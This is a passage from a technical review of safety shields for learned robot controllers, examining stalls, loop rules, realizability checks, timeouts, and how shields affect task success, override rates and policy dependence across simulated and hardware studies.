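One remedy is to add the task to the shield's rule. Oh, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Winning a Won Game*, built a filter that keeps a robot in states from which it can still reach a target safely and then remain there. They compared it with two simpler filters on a simulated Unitree Go2, a four-legged robot that had to jump a 25 cm gap. All three filters worked on top of the same policy, which just walked towards the far side. Each ran for 1,000 episodes, with disturbances pushing the robot:

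| What the filter preserves | Safe | Safe and successful | Safe but unsuccessful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety only | 85.6% | 0.7% | 84.9% |
| A safe way to the far side | 63.4% | 63.3% | 0.1% |
| A safe way there and safety afterwards | 86.9% | 86.9% | 0.0% |

The safety rate alone barely distinguishes the first filter from the third. With the second filter, which had a badly chosen progress rule, the robot jumped but often fell on landing. The first row doesn't measure only over-blocking, because a walking policy presumably can't jump the gap by itself, so the filter had to supply the jump as well as permit it. Oh and colleagues show a successful crossing on the physical robot but give no success rate for it.

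They also simulated car races in which a shield slowed the task without stalling it. With the safety-only filter, the car stayed behind a slower opponent and averaged one overtake per race. With the full filter, it averaged 9.6. Both filters avoided collisions in about 98% of races. The car with the safety-only filter still finished its two laps, so the delay would not have shown up in a stall rate or a hold time. It did show up in the completion time, which was 111 seconds, compared with 97 with the full filter.

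Such a filter keeps the target reachable but does not force the robot to reach it. The proof guarantees that the target remains reachable if the filter's value functions are exact, and that the robot stays in the target safely once it gets there. A policy can satisfy the filter indefinitely while keeping the robot safely outside the target.

### Forbidding loops, and proving that an action exists

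Kim, Corsi and colleagues (2025), in *Realizable Continuous-Space Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, tackled loops directly. Their shield remembers the robot's recent positions, headings and actions, sorted into cells. It blocks an action if the robot has recently taken a similar one in a similar position. They tested it on a simulated robot that finds its way past unknown obstacles using laser distance readings, with 500 runs for each combination of policy and shield. Subtracting successes and collisions from 100% gives the share of runs that ended in neither:

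| Policy | No shield | Collision rule | Collision and loop rules | Both rules, closest safe action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert A | 10% | 13% | 10% | 8% |
| Expert B | 9% | 13% | 10% | 10% |
| Half-trained A | 22% | 24% | 21% | 20% |
| Half-trained B | 11% | 15% | 13% | 13% |
| Expert A without its laser readings | 0% | 60% | 52% | 30% |

The blind policy in the last row shows stalling most clearly. Without a shield, it crashed in 78% of runs. The collision rule prevented every crash but raised the success rate only from 22% to 40%. In the other 60% of runs, the robot moved back and forth until time ran out. The loop rule helped a little, and choosing the safe action closest to the policy's intended turn, instead of any safe action, helped more. For the other four policies, the differences are a few percentage points, about as large as the variation between repeats. Those policies also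 left 9 to 22% of runs unfinished without a shield, so a shielded robot's timeouts are hard to interpret without the unshielded baseline.

A rule against loops can itself leave a robot stuck. If the shield sorts actions into three cells and remembers the last 13 steps, a robot that stays in one place can soon use up all three cells. With these settings, the shield ran out of permitted actions in 288 of 500 test episodes. With 30 cells and a memory of 100 steps, it never ran out in 500 episodes, but Kim, Corsi and colleagues proved that it still can, because 100 remembered steps can cover all 30 cells. Testing alone would not have revealed this, since 500 episodes without a failure are still consistent with a failure rate of up to about 0.6%.

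The property they check is called realizability. A shield's rule $\varphi$ is realizable if

$$\forall o\;\forall h\;\exists a:\ \varphi(a,o,h),$$

where $o$ is what the robot observes, $h$ is what the shield remembers and $a$ is an action. In words, some permitted action exists for every observation and every memory. A program checks this before the robot runs. Rules about past positions can make such a check run forever, so the method covers only rules for which the current state and the action determine the relevant part of the next state.

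Realizability rules out only the first cause of a stall. The doorway rule is realizable because the robot can always stop, but stopping stalls the task. The proof also covers only the written rule, so it would have missed the fault in the humanoid's geometry code unless someone had included that routine in the model. It doesn't guarantee that the software finds the permitted action in time, either. Their shield gives its optimiser a time limit and then falls back on a simpler solver, and they list real-time speed as an open problem. The check can also reject a usable shield because of states the robot would never reach.

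The loop rule forbids repeating the same action in the same place, so a delivery robot waiting at an occupied doorway would have to move around instead of holding still. Kim, Corsi and colleagues ran all their tests in simulation, on this navigation task and on a simple world in which four agents swap sides without coming too close to each other. There are no hardware results yet on how often the rule prevents a stall or forces a pointless movement.

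### Timeouts

The simplest remedy is a timeout, which makes the robot do something else if a hold lasts longer than a set time. Engineers can estimate from an existing log how often it would trigger. On the humanoid, a one-second timeout would have triggered in both long holds, and in none of the others if those lasted half a second or less. A timeout of 0.04 seconds would have triggered ten times.

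How the robot responds to a timeout matters as much as the time limit. Repeating the failed check would not have ended the 61-second hold, but returning the arm to its starting pose did. The filter doesn't check that return motion, so someone has to make sure the path is clear. The iterative weakening of Jansen and colleagues loosens the shield after a timeout, which gets the robot moving but increases the risk.

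A timeout also makes hold times a less reliable measure of stalling. With a limit of one second, no hold can last much longer than that, however badly the shield works. A robot that backs away every second and then returns to the same spot never delivers its parcel, even though all its holds are short. The log should therefore count how often the timeout triggers and how often the robot makes progress afterwards.

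## What does the shield cost in task performance?

A shield that never stalls a robot can still make it slower or less accurate. The most direct way to measure this is to freeze the policy, so that it stops learning, and run it on the same tasks with the shield on and off. Any consistent difference then comes from the shield.

### One frozen policy, two runs of every task

In simulation, shielded and unshielded runs can be matched almost perfectly. *Detecting Is Not Choosing* (Bolla, 2026) tests a shield on a vision-language-action model that controls a simulated robot arm. At each decision, the shield runs the proposed half-second of motion in an exact copy of the simulator and checks for violations, such as pushing an unrelated object by more than 5 mm. If it finds one, it tries 15 other proposals from the same policy and, if those all fail too, two short fallback motions. Every shielded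 episode had an unshielded counterpart with the same task, layout and random noise in the policy's choices.

Across 200 such pairs on the LIBERO-10 benchmark, task success fell from 88.0% to 83.0%, but the share of episodes that were both safe and successful rose by 19.5 percentage points. The results differ because task success includes episodes in which the arm finished its task but knocked something over on the way. Pairing also makes it possible to count changes in each direction, not just the net gain of 47 safe episodes. The shield made 50 unsafe episodes safe and 3 safe ones unsafe.

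When the shield found a violation, it needed 5 to 8 seconds on average to examine the alternatives, and the robot then moved for only a quarter of a second. The simulation left out this delay because the simulator pauses until the shield finishes, whereas a physical arm would have to stand still during that time.

Experimenters can't repeat a physical trial this exactly, because sensor noise and passers-by change from run to run, but they can reuse the same goals or scenes and run many trials. *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters* (2026) compares shields with the unshielded policy on 50 scenes per task and reports success, collision and intervention rates side by side. Hazard-free control trials best isolate any loss in task performance caused by the shield. *VLA-Stem* (2026) runs such trials in three obstacle-free settings and finds that its shield does not reduce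 task success.

The comparison also needs a measure of task performance. Kim, Kothari and colleagues (2023), in *Transforming a Quadruped into a Guide Robot for the Visually Impaired*, built a four-legged robot that leads a person by a rigid harness. Their shield predicts where the robot and the person will be after each possible step and removes the steps that risk a collision. In simulation, adding the shield to a policy trained without it raised the share of collision-free episodes from 32% to 92%, or from 52% to 72% with noisy sensors. But they reported no success rate or speed for this test. "Stop" is one of the robot's ten actions, so a shield that permitted only that action would have kept close to 100% of episodes collision-free.

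On the physical robot, a blindfolded user completed three indoor routes of 121 to 146 m without a collision. The shield was on each time and there was no unshielded baseline for those routes, so these trials can't show how the shield affected task performance either.

### Early failures and misleading averages

A crash usually ends a run, so the unshielded robot may never reach the hardest part of the task. Suppose the hospital robot's route starts with 30 m of empty corridor, where it drives at 1 m/s, and ends with 30 m of busy ward, where it drives at 0.5 m/s. Without the shield, it crashes at the entrance to the ward, having averaged 1 m/s. With the shield, it finishes in 90 seconds, an average of 0.67 m/s. Comparing these averages makes the shield seem to slow the robot by a third, even if the shield intervened only for a moment at the entrance.

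Early failures can also make a shield look safer than it is. *VLA-Stem* found that a rival shield from *VLSA* (2025) had a low collision rate with moving obstacles partly because some runs failed the task before the robot had to get past the obstacle.

Completion times are even harder to compare. In *Distilling Privileged Control Barrier Functions into RGB-Only Safety Filters*, Yoo, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested a camera-based shield on a wheeled robot among walking people. They ran each combination of three policies and three locations ten times with the shield and ten times without it, for a total of 180 trials. The published average time was shorter with the shield in eight of the nine combinations, which suggests that the shield made the robot faster.

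However, the average counts every failed trial as 50 seconds, the time limit. If a share $p$ of trials succeeds and the successful ones take $\bar t$ seconds on average, the published figure is

$$T=50\,(1-p)+p\,\bar t .$$

For one policy outdoors, $T$ fell from 41.1 seconds without the shield to 36.8 with it, while successes rose from 3 to 5 out of 10. Solving for $\bar t$, the mean time of successful runs, gives 20.3 seconds without the shield and 23.6 with it. The same calculation shows that successful runs took longer with the shield in seven of the nine combinations.

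The simulated times in the same study cannot follow the stated rule. For the same policy and location, 37% of the unshielded trials failed. Under that rule, those failures alone would add 18.5 seconds to the average, yet the reported average is 10.2 seconds. This figure probably covers only successful trials, and by that measure the shielded trials look slower, at 12.2 seconds.

Average time over successful trials is also biased, because the shielded successes include difficult trials that would have ended in a crash without the shield. Comparing times only on tasks that the robot completed both with and without the shield avoids this bias. That comparison leaves out tasks the robot completed in only one of the two conditions, so the success rate should be reported with it.

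### 4,800 goals with a robot hand

A loose success threshold can also hide a loss of precision. Chuang and colleagues used two thresholds in an unusually large hardware test with the shield on and off, published in October 2026. Their 16-joint robot hand had to move a held object through a series of target positions and orientations without dropping it. The objects were a knife, a wineglass, a lightbulb and a rubber duck.

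Their residual shield, the network that adds a correction $\delta$ to every action, learned in simulation. At every step on which the hand still holds the object, the shield earns the reward below, where the action limit counts as 1:

$$r=\frac{1}{1+w\,\lVert\delta\rVert^2/16},$$

and a drop ends the episode, along with all further reward. The shield therefore learns to accept slightly less reward now if a correction prevents a drop later.

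A lower weight $w$ makes the shield stricter because it reduces the penalty for correcting actions. For a correction of half the action limit on all 16 joints, the reward for that step is 0.67 at $w=2$, 0.89 at $w=0.5$ and 1 at $w=0$, where there is no penalty. During training, $w$ varied between 0 and 2 and the network received it as an input, so an operator can adjust the strictness later without retraining. The main hardware test used $w=0.5$.

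The shield receives neither the goal nor a reward for reaching it, so it can't distinguish a risky movement that the task requires from one that achieves nothing. We should therefore expect some loss of performance.

Chuang and colleagues tested two policies for each object, with and without the shield, at six wrist orientations that included palm up and palm down. The "state policy" received the object's position from a motion-capture system, while the "depth policy" relied on a wrist camera instead. Each of the 96 runs had 50 goals of 10 seconds each, for a total of 4,800 goals and 13.3 hours. For a given object and orientation, all four combinations of policy and shield condition were tested on the same sequence of goals.

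A goal counted as reached at the coarse tolerance if the object came within 2 cm and 0.4 radians (23 degrees) of the target, and at the precise tolerance if it came within 1 cm and 0.2 radians. The object only had to be within tolerance for a moment, so we can't tell from either count whether the shield made the hand less steady.

| | State policy, shield off | State policy, shield on | Depth policy, shield off | Depth policy, shield on |
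|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coarse success | 95.2% | 91.5% | 71.8% | 66.7% |
| Precise success | 75.6% | 67.2% | 38.3% | 31.8% |
| Drops in 1,200 goals | 16 | 4 | 88 | 46 |
| Goals reached before first drop (of 50) | 31.8 | 42.9 | 17.8 | 26.0 |
| Time to first drop or end of run | 334 s | 465 s | 228 s | 354 s |

With the state policy, the shield lowered the success rate by 3.7 percentage points at the coarse tolerance and 8.4 at the precise one, so measuring only coarse success would have missed more than half of the loss.

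With the shield, the hand reached 44 fewer coarse goals and dropped the object 12 fewer times, or 3.7 lost goals for each prevented drop. At the precise tolerance, it lost 8.4 goals per prevented drop. The depth policy, which dropped things more often to begin with, lost only 1.5 coarse or 1.9 precise goals per prevented drop. Whether this tradeoff is worthwhile depends on how much harm a drop does, which is greater for a wineglass than for a rubber duck.

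The duck accounted for most of the loss with the state policy. Each object had 300 goals with the shield off and 300 with it on:

| Object | Coarse goals, off → on | Precise goals, off → on | Drops, off → on | Correction size (% of action limit) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lightbulb | 297 → 292 | 277 → 268 | 2 → 0 | 8.5 |
| Rubber duck | 291 → 262 | 255 → 194 | 7 → 2 | 15.4 |
| Knife | 288 → 281 | 234 → 216 | 4 → 1 | 9.3 |
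| Wineglass | 266 → 263 | 141 → 128 | 3 → 1 | 8.9 |

The shield raised the number of goals reached before the first drop from 31.8 to 42.9, even though it made the hand slightly less likely to reach any given goal. After a drop, a person put the object back and the run continued, so drops barely lowered the unshielded policy's overall success rate. For a robot working alone, the first drop might end the job, and goals before the first drop would then be the better measure. The shielded hand dropped the object only four times in 24 runs. This measure understates the shield's benefit because at least 20 of those runs went through all 50 goals without a drop and could have continued.

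The shield helped least when the depth policy handled the wineglass, reducing drops only from 51 to 40 in 300 goals. In recordings from the real hand, the depth policy's estimate of the glass's orientation was off by more than 45 degrees in 21% of steps, compared with 0.1% in simulation. The shield relied on the same camera, so its estimates of the glass were probably inaccurate as well.

### Lost performance without fewer drops

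In four further tests on the same hardware, the cost was larger or the safety benefit harder to find.

In the first test, the depth policy had to spin the lightbulb about its own axis while holding it at a goal. The shield reduced the average from 1.24 to 0.74 turns per goal with the palm up and from 0.63 to 0.36 with the palm down, a loss of about 40% in both positions. The bulb never fell, with or without the shield, so this test shows no benefit from it. The number of goals reached hardly changed (46 to 43 and 44 to 41, out of 50), so the success rate alone would not have shown most of the loss.

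The next test used goals largely outside the policy's training range, with the palm down and 50 goals per object. The state policy reached 149 of the 200 goals at the coarse tolerance without the shield and 124 with it. The number reached decreased from 42 to 28 for the duck and from 28 to 19 for the wineglass, but rose slightly for the knife, from 37 to 39. The average corrections were larger than on the ordinary goals, between 11.9% and 21.7% of the action limit, but they didn't reduce the number of drops. The wineglass fell out of the hand twice in each condition, and no other object fell.

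Chuang and colleagues infer that the policy was already careful with difficult goals. They observed that many drops come from grasps that look stable, after a barely visible change in how the fingers move. A shield that corrects more in unfamiliar positions can therefore intervene at the wrong moments.

In the third test, the arm swung the hand around for 30 seconds while the depth policy kept an object turning. The object stayed in the hand in 32 of 40 trials without the shield and 38 of 40 with it. At the higher of two lightbulb positions, the hand kept hold of the bulb in 7 of 10 trials without the shield and all 10 with it. But in three of those ten shielded trials, the fingers barely moved and the bulb stopped rotating. If success means only that the hand still held the bulb, these three trials count as complete successes.

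The last test used the depth policy within longer jobs:

| Job | Completed, shield off | Completed, shield on |
|---|---|---|
| Pick up a wineglass, flip it and flip it back | 7 of 10 | 6 of 10 |
| Screw in a lightbulb until it lights | 4 of 5 | 3 of 5 |
| Pick up a rubber duck and place it upright | 7 of 10 | 3 of 10 |

The shield ran at a laxer setting here, $w=1.5$, and still did worse on all three tasks. The numbers are too small to establish how large the effect is, or whether there is one at all for the glass and the bulb. The tasks also differ greatly from the training. For example, a bulb in a socket can't move freely. Chuang and colleagues couldn't identify the cause of the worse performance.

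### What other shields cost at the same drop rate

A loss of performance means little unless another shield could have prevented the same drops with a smaller loss. Chuang and colleagues compared their shield with two alternatives in simulation, using the duck, the state policy and about 51,000 goals per setting. Both learn a score for how safe an action is. The "switching shield" lets the policy act until the score predicts a drop, then switches to a learned fallback. The "smooth shield" looks for the action closest to the policy's proposed action that still scores well enough.

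| | Coarse success | Precise success | Drops | Correction size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No shield | 92.1% | 88.4% | 9.1% | – |
| Residual shield, $w=0.5$ | 91.3% | 80.1% | 4.5% | 15.3% |
| Smooth shield | 82.0% | 70.8% | 4.8% | 17.2% |
| Switching shield | 79.3% | 71.3% | 8.2% | 16.5% |

The residual shield reached about nine percentage points more goals than the smooth shield at either tolerance, with nearly the same drop rate. All three shields made corrections of similar size, so correction size alone would not have predicted this difference. The switching shield had the worst trade-off, losing 13 percentage points of success at the coarse tolerance while reducing drops by about one point.

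The residual shield again looks better on coarse success than on precise success. It halved the drops while lowering coarse success by less than one point, but precise success fell by more than eight points. Its coarse score also comes from the best of three training runs, which Chuang and colleagues selected for reaching the most goals. Averaged over the three runs, the shield had 80.4% coarse success and 3.8% drops. Chuang and colleagues selected the other two shields in the same way, so the comparison is fair, but a team that trains a single residual shield should expect a larger loss in task success.

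The strictest setting, $w=0$, reduced the duck's drops further, to 2.5%, but coarse success fell to 70.4%. With the knife, the same change barely affected coarse success, which stayed above 94%. A variant with a different penalty on corrections dropped the duck in only 1.3% of goals, the lowest rate of the variants tested, but reached only 21.7% of goals.

How a shield corrects the policy also affects task performance in vision-language-action models. *Neuro-Symbolic Safety Guidance for Vision-Language-Action Models via Constrained Flow Matching* (2026) compares a shield that corrects one action at a time with a method that steers the whole planned trajectory around obstacles. On the SafeLIBERO benchmark, the trajectory method avoided collisions in 82.8% of trials and completed 81.6% of tasks, while the single-action shield avoided collisions in 77.9% of trials and completed 68.1% of tasks.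 Correcting single actions often led to long detours or deadlocks.

### When a shield improves the task

A shield can raise the success rate when unsafe events are a major reason why the policy fails. Let $f$ be the share of unshielded trials that fail because of a crash or drop, $c$ the share of those that the shield prevents, and $q$ the share of the rescued trials that the policy then completes. If $s$ is the unshielded success rate and the shield spoils a share $k$ of those successes, the success rate rises when

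$$f\,c\,q > s\,k .$$

This assumes that the shield doesn't help with any other kind of failure. The gain can then never exceed $f$.

With the state policy on the real hand, drops affected only 1.3% of goals, so preventing them could add little to the success rate, and even a small disturbance outweighed the gain. In simulated tests of the same hand, the policy dropped the lightbulb in 6.5% of goals. The shield reduced this to 2.4%. It also raised coarse success from 93.8% to 97.2% and precise success from 92.1% to 94.9%.

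Without the shield, the wheeled robot of Yoo and colleagues collided in 51 of its 90 real trials. With it, collisions fell to 19 and successes rose from 37 to 62, while timeouts increased from 2 to 9. On a physical humanoid, all six shields in *Latent Safety Filtering for Humanoid Locomotion Using Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability* improved both obstacle avoidance and task completion. *VLSA* reports that its arm needed fewer execution steps in cluttered scenes with the shield because it no longer got stuck on obstacles.

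Even when a policy crashes often, adding a shield doesn't always make it succeed more. In a lobby, one of the locations Yoo and colleagues simulated, a policy succeeded in 65% of trials without a shield and 78% with theirs. An older shield, which stops the robot whenever none of its sampled actions passes the check, increased collision-free trials from 65% to 76% but cut successes to 22%, and more than half of its trials timed out.

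Robots with equal success rates can also behave very differently. In an early simulated study, *Provably Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Manipulation in Human Environments*, Thumm and Althoff (2022) trained a six-joint arm to reach random positions beside a person at a workbench. The person's movements came from motion-capture recordings. Every 4 milliseconds, the shield checked whether the arm could still stop completely before the person could reach it. If not, the arm followed a braking trajectory that the shield had already verified.

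The shielded and unshielded agents both ended with a success rate of about 65%. The unshielded agent had a dangerous collision in roughly 20% of episodes and the shielded one in none. About 25% of the shielded agent's episodes timed out, mostly because the person blocked the way to the goal. In another 10%, the recorded person walked into the stationary arm, which Thumm and Althoff counted as a safe collision.

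In a second task, the person stood on the shortest path to the goal. Only the shielded agent learned to go around the person and reach the goal, while the unshielded one still collided in about a quarter of episodes late in training. But Thumm and Althoff trained the two agents separately, so both results combine the shield's effect on a trained policy with its effect on what the agent learned during training.

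## What happens to the numbers when the policy learns under the shield?

A change in a frozen policy's intervention rate must come from the shield or the tasks, but a policy that is still learning can also change the rate by proposing different actions. Suppose the hospital trains its delivery robot for a month with the shield on, and the share of steps with an override falls from 10% to 2%. The policy may have become safer, for example by braking for occupied doorways before the shield has to. It may have become overcautious, taking a long detour around every doorway. Or the tasks may have become easier, perhaps because the month ended in a holiday and the corridors were empty.

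Training a policy under a shield can hide the shield's over-blocking. If the shield needlessly blocks a short route, the policy eventually stops proposing it. The needless overrides disappear from the log, but the robot still loses the time. Könighofer and colleagues describe such a detour in simulation, where a delivery drone learned to fly the long way round a building under a zero-risk limit.

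The opposite failure is a policy that relies on the shield. If the shield always brakes in time, the policy may never learn to brake, and the robot would drive into people with the shield off.

### Why training can leave the override rate open

A learning policy earns its reward for what the robot does, not for what the policy proposed. With the doorway barrier from earlier, a robot 0.8 m from an occupied doorway moves at 0.8 m/s whether the policy asks for 0.8 or 1 m/s. More generally, let $F(s,a)$ be the action that the shield executes when the policy proposes $a$. A shield that leaves permitted actions alone satisfies

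$$F(s,F(s,a))=F(s,a),$$

so proposing $a$ has exactly the same consequences as proposing the corrected action directly. Two policies can therefore move the robot identically, one with an override at every such step and the other with none. Task reward alone gives training no reason to prefer either.

*Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025) proves that training under a shield need not limit the performance a safe policy can reach, as long as the same shield stays on afterwards. The proof assumes a perfect shield, which blocks only unsafe actions. The result applies to the executed behaviour, so it doesn't guarantee a low override rate.

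The usual way to lower the rate is to subtract a penalty from the reward, such as

$$r' = r-\alpha\,\lVert a_{\text{proposed}}-a_{\text{executed}}\rVert^2 .$$

In theory any positive $\alpha$ is enough, because the policy can avoid the penalty without losing task reward by proposing the action the shield would have executed anyway. *Safety Filtering While Training* (Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig, 2024) makes a similar argument but adds that the choice of $\alpha$ affects the result in practice.

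An earlier simulated test shows how much that choice can affect the results. In *Reducing Safety Interventions in Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Thumm, Pelat and Althoff (2023) trained a robot to drive to the correct button among moving obstacles and gave it a fixed penalty each time the shield stepped in. A penalty of 0.01 had no effect on the intervention rate. A penalty of 0.1 taught the agent to put avoiding the shield above everything else, so it would have ranked best in the study on intervention rate alone, even though its task performance collapsed.

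Random exploration is one likely reason penalties make policies overly cautious. Suppose the delivery robot's policy varies its speed commands at random, with a standard deviation of 0.1 m/s, to find better commands. If the commands average 0.8 m/s, the permitted maximum, half of them are too fast and incur a penalty. Lowering the average to 0.6 m/s reduces that share to about 2%, but makes the robot a quarter slower than the limit allows.

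### Fewer emergency stops through earlier overrides

Thumm and colleagues also trained a simulated six-joint arm to reach targets beside a moving person. In a failsafe intervention, the shield takes over and stops the arm. The trained agent triggered one in 2.5% of its decisions, down from a high of 7.5% early in training. The task stayed the same and the trained arm performed it well, so easier tasks or overly cautious movement probably don't explain the drop.

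To reduce the rate further, they changed when the check happens. Each policy decision lasts for many shield steps. The shield verifies only the next short step followed by a braking manoeuvre, so it can let a movement begin and then stop it halfway. Their two remedies check the whole movement, with braking at the end, before it starts. If the check fails, "proactive replacement" tries random actions until one passes, and uses a neutral action if none does. "Proactive projection" finds the farthest point towards the intended destination that the arm can reach without entering any space the person might occupy.

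Both remedies cut failsafe interventions by a factor of ten, to about 0.25% of decisions. Replacement did not reduce task performance, and projection reduced it slightly. However, the 0.25% counts only failsafe interventions, and a replaced or projected action is also an override because the arm doesn't do what the policy proposed. Total overrides may even have risen, since the person sometimes moves away before a movement ends, in which case the original shield would not have intervened. The remedies are still useful if a gentle early correction is easier on people and motors than abrupt braking.

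All these rates come from simulation. Thumm and colleagues also ran the agents on a real Schunk arm and describe smoother movements and fewer interventions with the two remedies, but they provide only a video as evidence and no table of rates.

### A shield in training, or one added afterwards

*Shielded Reinforcement Learning for Hybrid Systems* (Brorholt, Jensen and colleagues, 2023) compared training a policy under the shield with adding the shield only after training, in simulation. In one task, a car had to drive as close as possible behind another without crashing. The policy trained under the shield had a cost of 6,912, which was 39% lower than the 11,371 for the policy shielded only after training. The training shield removed forbidden actions before the policy chose, so the two policies could not have been compared by intervention rate.

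For the shield added afterwards, they also tested different ways of choosing among several safe substitutes:

| Choice of substitute action | Cost | Overrides |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 11,371 | 13.5 |
| Fewest later overrides | 11,791 | 11.4 |
| Lowest cost | 10,768 | 17.4 |

The version with the best performance had the most overrides, 29% more than random choice.

Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues made the comparison on hardware, with a small Crazyflie quadrotor that had to fly a figure-eight within position limits. They flew each policy five times with the shield on and measured the return, which is the total reward, out of a possible 375. A policy trained with neither a shield nor a penalty for breaking the limits scored 263.5. The best policy trained under the shield scored 316.1, or 20% more, but a policy trained with only the penalty scored 311.7. Most of the gain therefore came from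 teaching the policy about the limits, which the penalty did without a shield.

The results contain no override rates, but they do include a measure of how abruptly the commands changed. When a shield keeps overriding a policy's commands, the drone can jitter, which control engineers call chattering. The measure was 237 for the policy with neither shield nor penalty and 154 for a shield-trained policy with $\alpha=10$. The shield-trained policy's return was 305.5, slightly below the best.

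Zhang, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *FAITH*, trained the shield and the policy together. The policy receives only the task reward, but it experiences the corrected movements during training and can adapt to them. In simulation, a 29-joint Unitree G1 humanoid had to walk at commanded speeds without entering areas that stood for people. The alternative was a conventional barrier shield on the walking command, added to a policy that had trained without it:

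| | Safe trials | Return |
|---|---|---|
| No shield | 80.37% | 2,428 |
| Barrier shield added afterwards, stricter | 99.95% | 2,182 |
| Barrier shield added afterwards, laxer | 99.71% | 2,362 |
| FAITH | 99.95% | 2,365 |

FAITH kept 97% of the unshielded return. Its return was 8% higher than that of the stricter barrier shield at the same safety rate. The laxer barrier shield matched FAITH's return but had about 12 unsafe trials in 4,096, compared with FAITH's 2. FAITH also adjusts every joint target, while the barrier shield adjusts only the walking velocity, so training can't explain all of FAITH's advantage.

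An ablation on a simulated driving task comes closer to isolating the effect of training. When the policy no longer trained through the shield, its return fell from 19.2 to 9.0, and safe trials fell from 100% to 98.4%. The shield also changed somewhat, because it learns from the policy's data. Zhang and colleagues then froze a finished shield and trained a new policy through it. This pair was safe in every trial and had a return of 18.5, so the shield also worked with a policy it hadn't been trained alongside.

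The hardware evidence for FAITH is qualitative, and Zhang and colleagues report no safety or harm statistics for the physical robot. They pushed a G1 standing near boxes that represented a protected area. After a light push, it regained its balance and stayed clear of the boxes, and after a strong one, it fell away from them. In simulation, FAITH's readiness to fall lowered its return. Under pushes, it was safe in 85.5% of trials with a return of 80, while the strictest barrier shield was safe in 84.5% with a return of 116.

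### Switching the shield off after training

The most direct test for a policy that leans on its shield is to remove the shield and run the policy again. Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues did this in a simulated version of the quadrotor task, with a maximum return of 250:

| Training | Return, shield on | Return, shield off |
|---|---|---|
| No shield, no penalty | 200.2 | 222.1 |
| Shield, $\alpha=0.1$ | 212.6 | 11.2 |
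| Shield, $\alpha=1$ | 214.1 | 31.2 |
| Shield, $\alpha=10$ | 210.7 | 210.7 |
| Shield, $\alpha=100$ | 202.4 | 202.3 |

The four shield-trained policies perform similarly with the shield on. The one with $\alpha=1$ does best, but it can barely fly the course without the shield. A larger penalty removes this dependence on the shield, and at $\alpha=100$ the return is about 5% below the best shielded return.

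A policy that still performs its task without the shield isn't necessarily safe without it. All the policies broke the limits once the shield was off, although those trained with larger penalties did so less. The return doesn't reflect this because the figure-eight extends slightly beyond the position limits, so a drone earns more by following it exactly and breaking them. This is also why the policy trained without a shield scored higher with the shield off. A removal test therefore needs to report violations and return separately.

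Könighofer, Rudolf and colleagues (2022), in *Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, found dependence in a two-player version of the computer game Snake. They ran each finished policy for 1,000 games with and without a shield that prevents collisions:

| Training | Wins, shield on | Wins, shield off |
|---|---|---|
| No shield | 913 | 870 |
| Shield | 906 | 698 |
| Strict shield, penalty for blocked moves | 919 | 776 |
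| Lax shield, penalty for blocked moves | 925 | 741 |

An agent trained without a shield learns to avoid moves that lead to crashes, because crashing loses it points. A shield blocks those moves, so an agent trained under one can keep rating them highly. Penalising blocked moves helped, but the shielded agent still did not catch up with the one trained without a shield. Könighofer and colleagues suggest that the penalty is hard to learn from because it often applies to a move that would lead to a crash only several steps later.

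Carr, Jansen and colleagues (2023), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability*, obtained a result that points the other way. Their agents moved through six simulated grid worlds that they could only partly observe. Some trained under a shield for 1,000 episodes and then lost it, either at once or gradually. The counts below are averages over the six worlds, for 5,000 episodes:

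| Training | Violations during learning | Violations after learning |
|---|---|---|
| Never shielded | 3,153 | 1,023 |
| Shield removed at once | 1,867 | 502 |
| Shield removed gradually | 27 | 5 |

Here, the agents that started under a shield ended up safer without it. The results probably disagree because these agents kept learning after the shield was gone, whereas the Snake agents did not. Carr and colleagues measured how well the shield prepares agents for further training, while the Snake test measured how much a finished policy depends on the shield. Even the gradual method caused 27 violations along the way, which could mean 27 collisions on a physical robot.

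Violation counts alone also make overly cautious agents look better than they are. In one of the grid worlds, an unshielded agent learned to stay in a corner that the other robot couldn't reach. Its average reward was −100, while the best possible was 991.

*CBF-RL* (2025) provides hardware evidence that a policy trained under a shield need not become dependent on it. Its policy for a Unitree G1 trained under a barrier-based shield, with a reward that also favoured safe actions. The physical robot then avoided obstacles and climbed stairs with no shield running. Like the larger penalties in the quadrotor study, the extra reward gave the policy an incentive to learn the safety rule itself.

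### Dividing the credit between policy and shield

Removing the shield is too dangerous on many physical robots. *Who Earns the Safety?* (Wang, 2026) proposes scoring the policy's proposals as well as the executed actions. The tests used simulated building heating, where a violation means an uncomfortable temperature, so there is no evidence yet from robots.

Each command passes through two layers of protection. A barrier-based projection turns the proposal $\tilde u$ into $u^P$, and a "runtime guard" then turns $u^P$ into the executed command $u$, mainly by keeping it within the range of commands from earlier safe operation. Let $f$ predict the next state and $h$ be the smallest safety margin in that state, negative if there is a violation. The scores are

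$$V_{\text{pre}}=\max\big(0,-h(f(x,\tilde u))\big),\qquad V_{\text{post}}=\max\big(0,-h(f(x,u))\big),$$

and the total correction is $\lVert u^P-\tilde u\rVert+\lVert u-u^P\rVert$. $V_{\text{pre}}$ is the violation the model predicts if the proposal had gone straight to the heating, and $V_{\text{post}}$ is the one it predicts for the executed command. Three of the controllers scored as follows:

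| Controller | $V_{\text{pre}}$ | $V_{\text{post}}$ | Correction by projection | Correction by guard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed rules | 0.736 | 0.302 | 0.516 | 0 |
| Neural network | 0.035 | 0.050 | 0.086 | 0.504 |
| Neural network trained with a correction budget | 0.028 | 0.159 | 0.089 | 0.140 |

The budget reduced the network's total correction by 61%. The reduction came entirely from the guard, while the projection corrected as much as before. The proposals improved only slightly, and the predicted violation after both layers tripled. Reporting only the total correction would have hidden these results, and the 61% drop would normally have been read as progress.

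The budget itself is useful because it puts a price on corrections. Training minimises the task loss $L$ while keeping the average projection correction $I$ below a limit $B$, and adjusts a multiplier $\lambda$ after each round:

$$\lambda\leftarrow\max\big(0,\lambda+\eta\,(I-B)\big).$$

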